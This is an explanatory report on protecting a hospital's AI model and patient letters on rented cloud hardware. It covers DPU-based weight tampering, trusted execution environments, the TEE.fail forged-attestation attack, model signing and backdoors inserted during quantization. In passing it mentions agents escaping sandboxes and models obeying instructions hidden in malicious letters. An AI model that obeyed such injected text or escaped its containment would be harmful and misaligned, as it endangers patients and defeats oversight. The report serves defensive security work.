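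Eclypsium's report calls the weakness an "integrity gap" between the file that someone verified and the state that produces the answers (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). In the hospital's system, the signature check and measured boot would miss the change because it came after them. The input filter would pass the letter because it is ordinary, and the output filter would pass the answer because it is fluent and contains no password or forbidden topic. A doctor might catch the bad advice, but an agent that marks urgent referrals as routine could do so for weeks. In another of the report's examples, a small change makes a model more likely to write insecure code (Geller, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, 2026).

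An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry did not already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The usual protection is an input–output memory management unit, a circuit that limits which memory addresses each device can reach. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN, also considered the technique the same as in other direct memory access attacks, but he saw no reason to doubt the results. The demonstration therefore applies a known technique to a new target. The risk to the hospital depends on the cloud company's settings, which the hospital cannot inspect.

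The attack requires considerable access, and someone who controls a DPU in this way could probably copy the referral letters as well as alter the model. Such access is possible to get, however, because several BMC vulnerabilities that the researcher HD Moore disclosed in the summer of 2026 offer a way in. The two examples show that the attack can work, but not how often an attacker could change one belief and leave the rest of the model intact. Eclypsium also benefits from concern about firmware because it sells firmware protection, and ten months before the demonstration it announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). The outside experts' agreement is stronger evidence than either company's statement.

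Encrypting the memory would keep a DPU from reading the weights, though NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) from this protection. NVIDIA has also begun to use the DPU to enforce limits on AI agents. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a product that runs NVIDIA's Sentry software on a BlueField DPU to stop an agent that violates its policy, even if the agent has escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The DPU is well placed to monitor a compromised host, but if an attacker enters through the DPU, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, the hospital could lose this safeguard and have the model's memory exposed at the same time.

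A customer can also check the answer instead of the machine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The operator first computes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The customer then checks each reply's proof against the commitment. If someone alters the weights in memory, the reply will generally not match the commitment and the proof will fail. The customer does not have to trust the server's chips to make this check, but the operator's machine still handles the letters.

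FlashProve takes too much computation for routine use for now. Anthropic and its partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof was about 19 megabytes and the customer needed about 17 seconds to check it. Using FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. An auditor might accept that overhead to test a few replies, but the hospital could not accept it for every booking. The developers also do not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code agree in every detail.

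### Chips that enforce rules on their owners

The hospital wants a root of trust to protect its model from the machine's operator. Some researchers would also use one to limit what the chip's owner can do. Their best-known proposal is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It adds a second processor to monitor the accelerator and seals both in an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. The second processor could prove to an outsider that the owner had followed agreed rules, or block work that broke them. The design is flexible in that authorised parties could update the rules after the sale.

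In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) suggests that such chips could log training runs, cap the computing power available to unidentified workloads, detect large hidden deployments, or check a chip's location to enforce export controls. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants to keep open-weight models available to countries that cannot train their own. Gomes argues that limits on downloads push users towards unsupervised channels, while rules in the hardware would let models circulate and still give authorities something to check.

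Gomes's own paper cites research that raises a serious objection. In that research, training a model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to undermine its safety training. A cap on computing power would not stop a job that small, and a monitor that detects only multiplications may not distinguish it from the hospital's harmless tuning on referral letters. Logging and caps make more sense for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and which few organisations can afford.

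Existing chips are another difficulty because they have no such enclosure and will keep working for years. Some are already beyond the reach of regulators. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Smaller models also run on ordinary consumer computers. Owners of FlexHEG chips would have physical possession of them, with the time and tools to open them.

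The hardest objection to address through engineering is about who would write the rules. A government able to update them, or a thief who stole the update key, could spy on lawful work or switch off another country's hospitals. Gomes would give the task to an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. That would spread the power among states, but they would first have to agree on the rules and on who holds the keys.

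FlexHEG is still a proposal, but current GPUs already have some of what it needs, such as fused keys and signed reports about their firmware. Gomes lists attestation at scale, dealing with older chips and protecting civil liberties among the unsolved problems.

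## Trusted execution: running a model on a machine whose operator is not trusted

Measured boot can show the hospital which software a server started with, but it does not stop the cloud company's administrators from reading the server's memory afterwards. They control the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. A hypervisor can normally read everything those machines hold, including the referral letters while the model works on them.

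A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Confidential computing means using TEEs to protect data and code during processing. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In the hospital's case, the cloud company runs the chips, NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD secure them, and the hospital controls the letters.

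### Three claims

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) attributes three properties to a TEE. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. Integrity means the hardware detects tampering with that memory. Attestation works as it does for measured boot, except that the signed record covers the software loaded into the TEE.

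Unlike a TEE, which protects a program from whoever runs the machine, a sandbox protects the machine from the program inside it. The hospital may want a sandbox around the agent's tools to limit the damage from a hijacked agent, and a TEE around the whole system to keep the cloud company's staff from accessing the letters. Neither stops the model from obeying an instruction hidden in a malicious letter.

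A TEE does not guarantee availability either. The cloud company can cut the power or disconnect the network at any time, and chip makers exclude such attacks from the protection they promise.

Intel's earlier technology, SGX, protects part of a program, called an enclave. Newer server processors protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which lets customers run existing software with few changes. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine.

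### From an empty machine to the first letter

Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its model on old letters and wants to keep the new weights secret. It stores them in encrypted form on the cloud company's disks and keeps the key. The system then starts as follows:

1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine from an image (a file with all its software) that the hospital supplied. The CPU computes a digest of the software as it loads and encrypts the machine's memory with a key made for that machine alone.
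2. The GPU resets into its confidential mode, wipes its memory and checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then agrees on secret session keys with the driver inside the virtual machine.
3. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report on their software and configuration.
4. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the reports with reference values, which are the digests of approved versions.
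5. If everything matches, a key broker, a service that holds the hospital's key, releases it to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, sends them to the GPU through an encrypted channel and begins to accept letters.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the later version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traces the GPU's part of this exchange on an H100. The GPU combines the secret fused into it with digests of its firmware to derive the key that signs its report. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. The report's 64 records hold digests of firmware and settings. The verifier compares them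 with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA and rejects the GPU if any record fails to match.

Attestation depends on a GPU's settings as well as its firmware. NVIDIA offers developers a mode that keeps the GPU's performance counters on, although the counters could reveal something about the work in progress. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that attestation fails for a GPU in this mode, even though the chip and its firmware are genuine.

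NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives model decryption keys as an example of secrets that a customer should release only after attestation. The broker must also make sure that the key reaches the machine that produced the report. Commonly, the virtual machine creates a new key pair and puts a digest of the public key in its report. The broker then encrypts the hospital's key with that public key. An administrator who copies the message cannot decrypt it, because the matching private key exists only in protected memory.

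If the hospital used the public weights unchanged, it would have no secret model to release. It would still need the same check to protect the letters, which its gateway should send only to a machine whose reports have passed.

If the cloud company runs both the verifier and the broker, the hospital is relying on the party it distrusts to certify itself. The hospital could instead run both on a small server in its own building, though it would still depend on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation notices. The hospital must also maintain reference values for its own image. Every update changes the digest, so staff have to approve the new value and withdraw the old one if the old version had a flaw. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single event at startup, but advises customers in its release notes to repeat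 it regularly.

### Which links and memories the hardware encrypts

The GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. The two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a shared area of memory that the operator can also read. The virtual machine encrypts a letter and places it in the buffer, and the GPU copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. Answers return the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the encryption takes three inputs:

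(C, T) = Enc(K, n, P),

where K is the session key, n is a counter, P is the data, C is the encrypted result and T is a tag for detecting changes. The counter advances with every message, so the same letter sent twice looks different each time. The receiver keeps its own count. If someone records a message and sends it again, the counts disagree, the tag fails and the receiver rejects the message.

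Protection elsewhere depends on the GPU. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell, which includes the B200, followed it.

| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct encrypted access needs a compatible CPU |
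| Links between GPUs (NVLink) | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| The GPU's own memory | Unencrypted; hardware blocks access from outside | Access blocked from outside; no clear statement from NVIDIA that it is encrypted |

The last row is in dispute. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but NVIDIA's documents support a narrower claim. NVIDIA's engineers left the H100's memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, where an attacker would struggle to attach a probe. Gu and colleagues also note that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. For the B200, Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", an ambiguous phrase. The release notes list encryption of the traffic between another Blackwell GPU,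 the RTX PRO 6000, and its external memory chips, but have no equivalent entry for the B200.

The hospital should therefore assume that the B200's memory is protected by blocked access and by the difficulty of opening the package. This makes little difference against a remote administrator, because the hardware blocks the request either way. It matters more against someone with a laboratory and time to take the chip apart.

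Hopper's unencrypted NVLink is a larger gap. NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs and their switches to one virtual machine, so no other customer shares the links, but a large model's intermediate results cross them unencrypted. Blackwell closes this gap, but its software support lagged. The August 2025 release supported only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, while Asad and Grunseid could use eight by mid-2026. A buyer therefore needs to check the driver version as well as the chip. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the company's next generation.

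These protections should stop the attack that Eclypsium demonstrated, in which a compromised network processor rewrote a model's weights in memory. In confidential mode, other devices cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory or the protected part of the GPU's memory. The GPU also limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health.

### What the host can still observe

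Gu and colleagues tested how much a hostile host could learn from an H100 in confidential mode. They first tried to read every address in the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 registers do, so the researchers could not judge whether they are harmless.

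They also examined the messages between the driver and the GPU. The contents were encrypted, but most of the metadata was readable. A host could see which stage a command had reached, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the metadata. Large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so timing revealed something about their size. The researchers could only guess how CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running computations on its GPUs, protects prompts and weights.

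The reported leaks reveal the machine's activity but not the text of a letter. That activity can still be sensitive, since it might show when a clinic is busy. The tests covered one GPU at a time on one server.

The CPU deserves at least as much attention, because the confidential virtual machine holds every letter before the GPU receives it and fully controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies since 2022 that found flaws in AMD's or Intel's technology. Fixing many of these flaws requires a firmware update, so a verifier that accepts old firmware loses much of the protection.

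### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran models on one server with confidential computing on and then off, using the same disks, GPUs and model files. The server had Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss with confidential computing on |
|---|---|
| Model of 229 billion parameters, four GPUs | About 1.5% of throughput |
| The same model, eight GPUs | About 3% of throughput |
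| Model of 72 billion parameters, one GPU, patched software | Near zero at most loads; 6.5% in the worst test |
| Model of 8 billion parameters, one GPU, stock software | 34% to 39% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | About 10% to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Each step took 24% longer |

The GPU calculates at almost full speed in either mode. The losses come from communication, and part of the cost is a fixed charge for each instruction that the CPU sends to the GPU. An instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12.25. If the engine sends N instructions to produce the next token for each request, the extra time is

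N × 12.25 microseconds.

In one test, the inference engine vLLM sent about 185 instructions per step, which should add 2.27 milliseconds to the 4.51 milliseconds the step took without protection. Throughput should therefore fall to 4.51/6.78, or about 67% of normal, which matches the measured figure. Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of instructions and sending it as one. In an artificial test, recording reduced the protected step from 2.41 times its normal duration to 1.04 times.

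SGLang, another inference engine, lost its 34% to 39% for a related reason. It normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all the loss, but the standard versions of the engines did not yet include it.

Encrypting the traffic between several GPUs reduces performance, and software cannot remove this loss. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt and much less per step while generating the answer. On eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The hospital's agent reads a long letter and writes a short booking command, so its loss on eight GPUs could be closer to 14% than to 3%. A smaller model that fits on one GPU would avoid this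 problem.

Loading the model is also slower. In one test, data moved to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At those rates, a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3, but this delay occurs only when the engine starts.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have reason to want the overhead to look small, but they published the unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones. They measured only the overhead of the protection and assumed it was secure. They did not time attestation or virtual machine startup.

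NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance under confidential computing, but only two of its own 14 test results reached that figure. It ran a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 GPUs, using a different combination of load and prompt length in each test, and throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. Most hospitals can tolerate a loss in this range, so speed is no longer a strong reason to refuse confidential computing, provided that the software has the patches.

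### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that attestation reports can be forged. With physical access to the server and equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had all their security updates and counted as fully trusted under Intel's scheme. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. With a stolen key, the researchers could sign reports that a program was running in a TEE when it had no protection.

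The false reports also worked for AI systems. The researchers tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in confidential virtual machines. They forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not have to break the GPU. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

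One cause is the way server CPUs encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, which means that the result depends only on the key K, the memory address a and the data P:

C = E(K, a, P).

Memory encryption uses no counter, unlike encryption on the link between CPU and GPU, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who records the memory traffic can therefore recognise repetitions without decrypting anything, and these can reveal a secret if the observer knows how the program works. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that stronger encryption to protect as much as a terabyte. The company has told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption in existing CPUs with an update.

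The researchers also found that server CPUs had lost protection against replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of encrypted memory. Asad and Grunseid list replay among the kinds of tampering the hardware detects. The hospital should treat that claim with caution where an attacker has physical access to the machine.

The other cause is that all Intel attestation, for both SGX and TDX, depends on a single signing component. A key taken from one machine let the researchers sign reports for programs on any CPU. A dishonest operator might therefore be able to take a key from a cheaper, second-hand server instead of opening the one the hospital rents.

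AMD's processors were vulnerable too. The researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD server, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps to the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists the Xeon 6 family, which includes the CPUs in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark, among the affected processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Two months before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur of NVIDIA listed protection against devices that tap the main memory as a goal of confidential computing. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks,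 and it is hard to apply that exclusion to an attack a hobbyist can afford.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a large data centre with guards and cameras. It is much less reasonable for services that tell customers they do not have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues direct their criticism mainly at blockchain networks in which anyone can contribute a server. The owner of such a server has physical access, plenty of time and often a financial motive.

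Two remedies are coming into use. One is to prove where a machine is, so that customers can refuse any server outside a known data centre. The other is to keep a list of individual CPUs in secure places and give secrets only to those, so that a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would be useless. Both again require some trust in the operator, since proof that a server is in a cloud company's building is reassuring only if the company controls who enters it. They still help the hospital, which would have to trust one company it chose instead of anyone who owns a compatible server. A full repair would need memory encryption that is both randomised and fast enough for a terabyte, which Chuang and colleagues describe as a research problem.

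### Private inference as a service

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple both designs the chips and operates the machines, as a cloud company does with its in-house accelerators. It tries to compensate by publishing the servers' software for researchers to inspect and recording each version in a public log. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in that log. The servers are also designed to keep no data after answering, and they have no remote login for administrators.

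Apple also sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address, so an insider who had tampered with one server would find it hard to direct a particular person's requests to it. This limits the value of a physical attack like TEE.fail, because the attacker would receive only the requests that happened to reach that server.

With applications built on dstack, by contrast, Intel and NVIDIA make the chips and someone else operates them, which separates the roles as Schneier describes. But the operator may be a stranger, so the user has little to rely on except attestation, which is why a forged report did so much damage there.

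A confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company falls between the two. The chip makers are independent of the operator, and the operator has a reputation to protect and guarded buildings. The customer chooses the model but must do the checking that an iPhone does automatically. Apple built its service for its own devices and models, so to run an open-weight model the hospital would need the rented machine and staff who can maintain the reference values and interpret a failed report.

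### Whom the hospital must still trust

With a working TEE, the hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company's remote administrators not to read or alter the letters or the model. This holds only if the firmware is current and the hospital checks the attestation reports. The administrators can still interrupt the service, so the clinic needs a way to book appointments without it.

The hospital still has to trust anyone who can open the servers, including the data centre's technicians and, through them, the cloud company. To read the letters, the company could combine physical access with control of the host software, as TEE.fail requires. Contracts, audits and the risk of a scandal make this unlikely, but the hardware does not prevent it.

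Customers must also still trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. These companies made the keys, publish the reference values, and wrote firmware that outsiders can only partly examine. A mistake by any of them could expose every customer at once.

The hospital must also be trusted. If its image includes a remote login, its administrators can read the letters, and so can anyone who steals their passwords. The TEE also protects data only while the data is inside it. The agent sends patient names and dates to the booking system, and the gateway may write whole letters to a log. If either runs on an ordinary rented machine, a cloud administrator can read that data there.

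## Secure MLOps: signed models, registries and provenance

A TEE protects whatever the hospital loads into it, including a model file that someone swapped before it reached the server. Secure MLOps covers the steps before loading, from the developer's release through the hospital's registry to the machine that loads the weights.

### Four claims about one file

A supplier who calls a model "verified" may mean any of four things: the file is unaltered, a named party released it, that party built it as stated, or the model is benign. A hospital buying the model would want all four, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

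*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its other properties, such as a test score. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A". A hospital considering the model decides whether it trusts A before checking the signature. If A signs a statement that the model refused 99% of harmful requests in a test, the signature proves that A made the statement, but the hospital must still trust A about the test result. If the statement turns out to be false, the hospital can prove that A made it and stop trusting A.

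| Evidence | Unaltered? | Released by a named party? | Built as stated? | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | Yes, if the reference digest comes from a safe place | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, since the moment of signing | Yes, if only that party can use the key | No | No |
| Signed provenance record | Yes, for the files whose digests it contains | It identifies whoever signed the record | Yes, if the signer is honest | No |
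| Bill of materials | No | No | In part: it lists components | No, though it helps to find components known to be bad |
| Malware scan | No | No | No | In part: it found no dangerous code that it recognises |

A digest is only as trustworthy as its source, because an intruder who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the digest beside it. The intruder would also need the developer's private key to forge the developer's signature.

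*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) compares two kinds of provenance record that software companies already use. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework whose records state which source and build environment produced a file. With in-toto, a project's owner writes down the expected steps and who may perform each one, and a checker compares signed records of the actual steps with that plan. A hospital's plan for a model might list downloading, fine-tuning, testing and approval, with a different employee responsible for approval. A bill of materials lists a model's components, which may include the base model and datasets, but it doesn't prove that anyone combined them in the way described.

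Malware scans look for dangerous code in model files, not for bad behaviour that a model has learned, and developers often ignore the results. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) referenced in the public code of at least one project. One small sentiment classifier had about 655,000 downloads despite a warning that its file could run arbitrary code. These references show that public warnings often fail to reach the people who choose models, although they do not prove that live applications load the models.

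### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing models in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature for the whole set of files that make up a model: weights, configuration, tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) and anything else the developer includes. The procedure has five steps:

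1. **Hash.** The signing program computes a digest of every file. For very large files it can hash portions in parallel.
2. **Build the manifest.** It writes the file names and digests in one list, in a fixed order and format, so that the same files always give the same list.
3. **Sign.** The developer signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
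4. **Log.** If the developer uses Sigstore, a free signing service, a public log records the event.
5. **Verify.** The hospital checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digests of its own copies and compares them with the list.

If the developer's files are f₁ to fₙ, the manifest M is the list of pairs (nameᵢ, H(fᵢ)) and the signature is

S = Sign(private key, M).

The hospital accepts its copies g₁ to gₙ only if the signature S is valid for M under the developer's public key and H(gᵢ) = H(fᵢ) for every i. These checks do not cover unlisted files that someone adds to the folder, so the hospital should reject those too.

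The developer can sign with an ordinary long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign models in the developer's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates instead. The training system proves its identity through an existing login, receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature and certificate in the log. The hospital can still verify the model years later because the log shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid. Someone at the company who reads the log can also spot a model that an insider secretly signed in the company's name.

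CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It advises users to verify the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. If the hospital fine-tunes the model, the digests change and the developer's signature no longer matches. The hospital then has to sign the new files itself, and it can include the original model's digest in its own record so that an auditor can trace the model back to its source.

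### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the hubs. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Customers can use NVIDIA's certificate to verify that NVIDIA published that copy, but they rely on NVIDIA for the claim that the weights came from Meta. Customers who follow the instructions also download the certificate from the catalogue's own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers might replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful customer would obtain the certificate once, check it by another route and keep it.

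Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tried signing models automatically when their authors upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Kaggle has integrated the format but describes only a prototype and an experiment, so it is weak evidence that ordinary Kaggle models have signatures. In the prototype, the signature names the author's Kaggle account, which would expose an impostor who opens an account under a name resembling Meta's but not someone who had stolen Meta's password.

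Hugging Face matters most to the hospital, since open-weight models usually appear there. In 2025, Sigstore named it as a hub that could build in the signing library, but OpenSSF reported that only NGC and Kaggle had done so. Hugging Face does show warnings from outside scanning companies, and its users seem to ask for little more. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how Python programs load the flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns included code to verify a model's origin.

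A hospital that wants to use an unsigned model can compute the files' digests when it first downloads them, test the model and sign the approved files with its own key. It can then detect later changes to the files, but it can't tell from its own signature whether the first download matched the developer's files. It can reduce that doubt only by comparing its digests with those of the developer or other users.

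### The case for relying on secure registries

Signing requires publishers to sign their models and users to verify the signatures, and many developers don't do it. Some engineers therefore think the effort would be better spent on securing the few widely used registries. If a hub requires publishers to log in with two factors, controls who can change a model and keeps an audit log, a user who downloads directly from it over an encrypted connection has good reason to trust the file even without a signature.

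Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, accept that signing can be redundant for a download that stays inside a well-secured registry, but they argue that files also travel outside it. Companies keep copies on internal servers, mirrors serve distant users, and some organisations carry files on a disk to machines with no internet connection. The registry's login rules and logs don't cover these copies, but a signature travels with the file.

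They also doubt that registries are as secure as the argument requires. In 2013, intruders broke into RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, and its staff had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016, a bug there could have let an attacker replace certain packages. Two incidents at one registry don't establish how often registries fail, and the paper is a position paper with no measurements. Its conclusion about mirrors also follows partly from its assumption that mirrors are untrustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for the hospital, though, because its model passes from the hub to the hospital's registry, then to the cloud company's storage and then to a GPU server, and only the first transfer involves the hub.

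The developer's signature is most useful at the first download, where it protects against a compromised hub. The hospital does not need it for the later transfers, because it can detect any change by checking against its own record of the approved digests.

Attackers can also exploit registries through dependency confusion. Someone publishes a package on a public registry under the name of a company's private one, with a higher version number, and the company's software fetches the fake one instead. McCann, who works for a company active in this field, notes that a researcher used this attack in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations, and proposes that every registry add its own signature to whatever it distributes. Accepting a package only if the expected publisher signed it would be simpler and would stop many such attacks, but it requires publishers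 to sign and would not tell an investigator which registry had delivered the file.

### Checking the file on its way to the server

Many organisations run models with Kubernetes, which can check a program before it starts and, for example, refuse it if it lacks an approved signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studied why such checks do not work for most models, using KServe, a popular add-on for serving models.

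With KServe, the request to start a model usually contains only an address in object storage, a cloud service that holds large files. Kubernetes approves the request, and a helper program then downloads whatever is at that address. Checks at the approval stage can't inspect the model file because it hasn't been downloaded yet. If an attacker replaced the file in storage, KServe would load the replacement under a valid approval.

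The hospital has two remedies. One is to package the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for ordinary software. The request then contains the image's digest, and the system that fetches the image must deliver bytes that match it. This also saves time on servers that have run the model before. A 140-gigabyte model was ready in 11.7 seconds from a stored copy, compared with 40.7 minutes when fetched again from object storage. However, the first download took about twice as long as an ordinary one.

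The other remedy is to check inside the helper program, which does see the bytes. The cost depends on when it computes the digest.

| Time to deliver the model | 14 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Digest computed during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Digest computed in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s (7% longer) | 3,406.8 s (53% longer) |

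Hashing during the download adds less than 0.1%, because the processor can hash data much faster than the data arrives. Hashing in a separate pass adds about 20 minutes for the larger model, because the server has to read the whole file from disk again. These figures come from one server with a modest disk, where the large download ran at only about 63 megabytes per second. On a much faster connection, hashing might not keep up. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, though that time shouldn't grow with the size of the model.

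Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, move the hashing to the GPU. An ordinary hash function processes a file from beginning to end, which suits a GPU badly. Their system can instead split the data into blocks, hash them all at once and then combine the digests in pairs. For four blocks with digests h₁ to h₄, the result is

H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)).

This was up to 269 times as fast as the CPU baseline for models. It also works when data moves straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the CPU and any conventional check that runs there. At such speeds the hospital could verify the weights at every load. It would still need attestation to show that the model running an hour later came from the verified file.

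Kliukovkin's proposed check can require an exact digest, a signature from an approved identity, or both. If an attacker who controls the storage puts back an old version that the developer withdrew because of a flaw, a check for only the developer's signature would accept it, as secure boot may accept old firmware, but an exact digest would not match. The proposal also blocks the model if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes, since an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature. However, this lets the same attacker keep the model from starting.

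Kliukovkin wrote both the study and the proposal, which the KServe community was still reviewing when the study appeared. The timings don't depend on whether KServe adopts the proposal, and the test programs and data are public.

### Quantized models

The file that people download is often not the one the developer signed. Weights stored as 16-bit numbers take up a lot of memory, so volunteers and companies publish quantized versions that use fewer bits per weight. A 4-bit version needs a little over a quarter of the space. If the hospital wanted to rent a smaller GPU, it would probably look for one of these.

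A common method divides the weights into small blocks and stores a whole number q for each weight and a shared scale s for each block. Leaving out an offset that some formats add, the model then uses

w ≈ s × q.

The quantizing program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It may prioritize weights that matter more in practice, according to a calibration file that someone made by running the model on sample text.

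The developer's signature cannot cover the quantized file, because every byte is different. Whoever quantized the model could sign the new file, and the hospital would then know who published it. But a dishonest publisher could insert a backdoor while quantizing and still sign the file validly, because the signature doesn't connect it to the original weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the only direct way to test fidelity is to repeat the quantization from the original weights and check whether the digests match.

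Researchers examined the 200 Hugging Face repositories of GGUF models with the most downloads as of August 2026. GGUF is a popular file format for quantized models. Two repositories contained no usable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization with confidence. The main cause is that GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantizing program. In 148 cases, the original weights and any calibration file were available, so only this build information was missing.

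The settings matter because of rounding. To compute a × b + c, some processors round the product and then the sum, while others round only once at the end. The results differ slightly, which is enough to make the program choose a different scale when two are almost equally good, and this changes the stored numbers.

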